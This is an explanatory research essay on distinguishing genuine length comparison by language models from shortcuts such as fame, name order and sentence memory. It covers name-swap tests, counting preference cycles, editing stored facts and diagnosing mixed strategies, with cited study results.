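No single test can show how a model chose between two rivers, because on every test at least two accounts predict the same result. The table shows what each account predicts for a model that uses only that method. The fame model treats the better-known river as longer, the order model always answers with the river mentioned first, and the memory model guesses when it has no memorized sentence to repeat. Percentages are averages over both orders of the names.

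| Test | Genuine comparison | Fame | Order bias | Sentence memory | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names | Same river | Same river | Other river | Same river, or a guess in the unfamiliar order | Comparison and fame |
| Ask for the shorter river | Other river | Other river | Same river | Other river, or a guess | Comparison and fame |
| Conflict pairs | Above 50% | Near 0% | 50% | High on remembered pairs, 50% on others | Order and memory, on unremembered pairs |
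| Fame-matched pairs at several gaps | Above 50%, rising unless already near 100% | 50% at every gap | 50% at every gap | Best on the gaps that writers compare most | Fame and order |
| Pairs absent from the training text | No drop | No drop | No drop | Drops to 50% | Comparison, fame and order |
| Triads | No cycles | No cycles | Depends on how the names are listed | Cycles | Comparison and fame |
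| Change a stored length | Answers follow the new length | No change | No change | No change | Fame, order and memory |

Word association predicts the same results as fame in all these tests, but its conflict pairs are those in which the shorter river is more closely linked to words like "longest".

Three tests are enough to rule out the pure shortcuts in the table. Swapping the names exposes order bias, pairs absent from the training text expose memory, and conflict pairs expose fame. A model that passes all three could still rely on a cue that nobody has measured. Changing a stored length is the best check for such a cue, because ideally it changes nothing else. Triads add less, but they can reveal a model that changes its method from pair to pair.

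### Counting cycles

A triad is a set of three entities that a model has compared in all three pairs. Its answers form a cycle if, for example, it ranks the Irtysh as longer than the Vilyuy, the Vilyuy as longer than the Rhine, and the Rhine as longer than the Irtysh. A researcher can find cycles without knowing the length of any river, and at least one answer in each cycle must be wrong.

A model that gives each river a fixed score can't produce a cycle, whether the score measures length, fame or word association, because the scores put all the rivers in a single order. So the absence of cycles can't distinguish genuine comparison from reliance on fame. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues acknowledge in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that counting cycles can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent, and a model that always picks the better-known river has that kind of bias.

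Memory can produce cycles because it stores an answer for each pair. If a model compares lengths correctly except that it repeats the false sentence "The Rhine is longer than the Irtysh", that pair will form a cycle with every river of intermediate length, including the Vilyuy. Guessing produces cycles too. If a model remembers correct comparisons for a share $c$ of pairs, chosen at random, and guesses on the rest, the expected share of triads with a cycle is

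$$\tfrac{1}{2}c^2(1-c) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-c)^2(1+2c)$$

The first term covers triads with two remembered pairs. These form a cycle only if the guessed pair is the longest and shortest rivers, which happens a third of the time, and the guess is wrong. The second term covers triads with at most one remembered pair, and a quarter of these form a cycle. A model that remembers 60 per cent of pairs and guesses the rest gets 80 per cent right and has cycles in 16 per cent of triads. A model with the same accuracy that compares fixed but imperfect estimates of length has no cycles.

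The result for order bias depends on how the researcher lists the names. If the names are always in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first one will produce a perfectly consistent ranking from A to Z. If the order is random, its answers will be no better than coin flips, and 25 per cent of its triads will contain a cycle, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles.

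*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) deals with this by calculating transitivity (the absence of cycles) separately for each listing order. The two rankings also need comparing with each other, because a model that always picks the first name would have no cycles in either order, but its whole ranking would reverse when the order changed. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4's choices in one group of moral dilemmas fitted a complete ranking of principles in one listing order but contained a cycle in the other.

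To count cycles, let $s_i$ be the number of entities that entity $i$ beats. A triad without a cycle has exactly one entity that beats the other two, so adding up the pairs of entities that each one beats counts every such triad once. The rest are cycles:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Suppose a model puts the Yangtze above four other rivers and the Rhine below all the others, while the Lena, Irtysh and Vilyuy each win two comparisons. In a triad without a cycle, one river beats the other two. The Yangtze does this in six triads and the Lena, Irtysh and Vilyuy in one each, which makes nine. Five rivers form ten triads, so the remaining one, made up of the Lena, Irtysh and Vilyuy, is a cycle.

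### How often models produce cycles

Pokharel and colleagues asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They report the coefficient of consistency, $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of triads with a cycle and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. In large sets, $T_{\max}$ is about a quarter of all triads, so the share with a cycle is about $(1-\zeta)/4$. Their $\zeta$ values of 0.79 to 0.93 mean that roughly 2 to 5 per cent of triads had cycles.

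*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which had models judge long answers to questions, reports higher rates than Pokharel and colleagues: 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Much of the difference may come from how the study counts triads. It treats a triad as untestable if the first two comparisons settle which answer is best. If its rates leave out these triads, and also those in which the first two comparisons settle which answer is worst, coin flips would score 50 per cent instead of 25. On the usual definition, the three rates would then be about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent, close to those of Pokharel and colleagues.

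In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran three of the tests on the same models. When Mistral-7B compared summaries of articles, 95 per cent of the sets of five summaries had no cycles, against 12 per cent for coin flips. But it kept its answer for only 60 per cent of pairs when the order of the two summaries changed, and correctly reversed its answer for only 51 per cent when the question asked for the opposite. Coin flips would score 50 per cent on both. A model can therefore rank items with almost no contradictions and still fail two simpler tests.

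None of these studies used remembered facts. The models compared descriptions or texts in the prompt, often with no objectively right answer. The closest to a factual task is probably Liu and colleagues' test on the order of events in short stories, in which 86 to 97 per cent of sets of five had no cycles. Lehmann and colleagues did use facts, but they paired each river with only a few others, so their 2,000 or so river pairs should contain only about ten complete triads. Comparing every pair among just 30 rivers would take 435 comparisons and give 4,060 triads.

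Like contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, cycles don't rule out genuine comparison. A model that recalls the Lena as 4,400 km long in one question and 4,200 km in another can produce a cycle even if it compares the recalled lengths correctly. Written reasoning may make such cycles more likely. When Llama-2-7B compared summaries in sets of five, the share of sets without a cycle fell from 88 per cent without reasoning to 43 per cent with it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with reasoning when models compared texts in pairs, even though accuracy improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that models apply slightly different standards in each comparison. River length has a fixed standard, so cycles there would probably come from variation in the lengths a model writes down.

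Cycles from shifting estimates should mostly involve rivers of similar length, while a remembered false sentence can cause cycles among rivers however much their lengths differ, so it is useful to know which items are involved. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cycles stayed about the same as the number of items grew, and they argue from this that the models' errors don't depend on how close two items are in rank. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because they varied the number by drawing random subsets of the same items, which have the same expected share of cycles as the full set, whatever causes the cycles.

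### Changing a stored value

Suppose a researcher changes the length a model has stored for the Irtysh from 4,248 km to 2,000 km without changing the river's fame. If the model compares lengths, it should now name the Vilyuy (2,650 km) as longer than the Irtysh, but still name the Irtysh over the Rhine (1,230 km) and the Yangtze over the Irtysh. If it chooses by fame, none of its answers should change. If it now names even the Rhine as longer, the edit may have linked the Irtysh with shortness in general or made the model less likely to name it at all. Comparing the Irtysh with several rivers therefore gives much better evidence than comparing it with one.

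*Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. Its dataset includes 1,171 comparative questions, such as whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The Blackhawks had won six and the Penguins five, so the researchers swapped the teams' totals to reverse the answer. They gave the new facts to Tülu models, which are built on Llama, by putting them in the prompt, by fine-tuning the model on them, or by using MEMIT, a method that directly changes the weights in the layers thought to store a fact. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers to comparative questions changed to the new correct answer.

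| Model and type of answer | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 41.4% | 14.1% | 34.4% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 54.0% | 51.0% | 3.6% |
| 13B, direct | 51.6% | 19.1% | 41.5% |
| 13B, with reasoning | 66.3% | 30.8% | 18.7% |
| 33B, direct | 74.9% | 12.9% | not tested |
| 33B, with reasoning | 84.9% | 24.9% | not tested |

The low rates after fine-tuning don't show that the models ignored stored values when comparing. Hua and colleagues divide the process into three stages: the model has to learn the new facts, recall them when it gets the question, and give an answer that follows from them. Fine-tuning usually made the new sentences more probable than the old ones, but the models seldom used the new facts in their reasoning. If a model learned 90 per cent of the new facts, recalled half of those, and answered correctly from 80 per cent of the facts it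 recalled, only 36 per cent of its answers would change, even if it never used a shortcut.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. Before MEMIT, 74 to 80 per cent of the models' reasoned replies to comparative questions reached an answer that followed from the facts they gave. Afterwards, fewer than 5 per cent did. A model damaged this badly might choose between two names at random, which would change about half of its answers. That could explain the 34.4 per cent figure for the smallest model's direct answers, which also rests on only about 128 questions.

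Editing one fact can also disturb others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit should cause. For example, an edit that moves Rome to France should also move the Colosseum there. In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods got only 19 to 26 per cent of the logically implied facts right after 100 edits to well-known entities. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a higher average, 63 per cent, for facts that should change, but the edits also disturbed 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. These unwanted changes are the bigger problem here, since the test is supposed to leave fame unchanged. A researcher should therefore ask the model which river is better known both before and after the edit.

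Fame can also affect whether an edit works. *LMEnt* (2025) tested false statements in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. These changed models' answers less when the training text often mentioned the subject together with the original answer. If the same is true of river lengths, edits to the lengths of famous rivers will fail more often, and the model will seem to judge those rivers by fame.

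Retraining on many documents that mention the new length may work better than a single edit. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models trained on synthetic documents about a false fact used it in rough numerical estimates, which, like comparisons, require a model to apply what it has stored. But a thousand documents about the Irtysh would also increase the model's exposure to the river. So a second copy of the model should train on the same documents with the true length, and neither set should compare the river with others or call it "mighty". The researcher could also ask how many days it would take to travel the whole river at 50 km a day. If the answer uses the new length but the comparisons don't change, that is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't compare lengths.

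### Diagnosing a mixed strategy

Suppose a model names the longer of two rivers if it is at least twice as long as the other, and otherwise names the better-known one. A researcher who doesn't know this rule tests the model on 400 pairs, half of them above that ratio and half below. The table shows how many pairs the model gets right.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer river is better known | 140 of 140 | 110 of 110 | 250 of 250 (100%) |
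| Conflict pairs | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Total | 200 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 310 of 400 (77.5%) |

Fame decides the answer for half of the pairs and has no effect on the other half. The averages don't show this split. They suggest a model that has some information about length but relies heavily on fame for every pair. A second model that randomly used length for 40 per cent of questions and fame for 60 per cent would be expected to have the same averages in the right-hand column.

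A researcher can tell these models apart by looking at the results for individual pairs. If the researcher asks about each pair in twelve ways, as Lehmann and colleagues did, the first model gets each conflict pair right either all twelve times or never, while the second gets each one right about five times. Sorting the pairs by gap then reveals the first model's rule. In Lehmann and colleagues' data, three wordings of the same question usually got the same answer, which suggests that models don't pick a method at random for each question.

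The first model also produces cycles, although length and fame each give a consistent ranking. For example, suppose three rivers are 1,000, 1,500 and 2,400 km long, and the shorter ones are better known. The model ranks the 1,000 km river above the 1,500 km one, and the 1,500 km river above the 2,400 km one, because it compares both pairs by fame. But it ranks the 2,400 km river above the 1,000 km one because it compares that pair by length.

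This bears on whether larger models choose between strategies, as Lehmann and colleagues believe, or always add up the same evidence. If a model adds each river's length and its degree of fame into one total, its choices can't form cycles. But if it adds a fixed bonus for the better-known river, however much better known that river is, it can make exactly the same choices as a model that switches strategies, including the cycles. Answer probabilities could separate these two, because a model with a fixed bonus becomes unsure as the ratio approaches two, while one that switches strategies could go straight from confidently naming the famous river to confidently naming the longer one.

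Averages could also mislead in a value-change test. If the researcher swapped the stored lengths of the two rivers in each pair, the answers would change for all 200 wide pairs and none of the narrow ones. The average rate of change would be 50 per cent, which would make the edit look as if it had only half worked.

### What limits the tests

Conflict pairs are harder than other pairs even for a model that ignores fame, because the two rivers tend to be closer in length. When fame and length are correlated, a famous river is less likely to be much shorter than an obscure one. With the correlation of 0.34 implied by Lehmann and colleagues' river pairs, and assuming fame and length follow bell curves, the average gap in length is about 23 per cent smaller in conflict pairs than in the rest. Tests therefore need to match the two groups by gap in length, or part of the difference in difficulty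 will look like an effect of fame.

Each added requirement leaves fewer pairs to test. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 72 per cent accuracy, a study needs about 240 independent pairs in each group. Many of Lehmann and colleagues' balanced subsets are far smaller. Asking about more pairs helps less than it seems to, because the pairs share entities. One wrong value for the jalapeño, for instance, could affect 44 of the 990 pepper pairs.

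The companies behind leading commercial models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check whether that text compares two particular rivers. Choosing obscure rivers on different continents makes it unlikely that the text compares them, but the model may also know less about their lengths. Training a model on invented rivers avoids both problems, but it doesn't show how the model compares the rivers it already knows.
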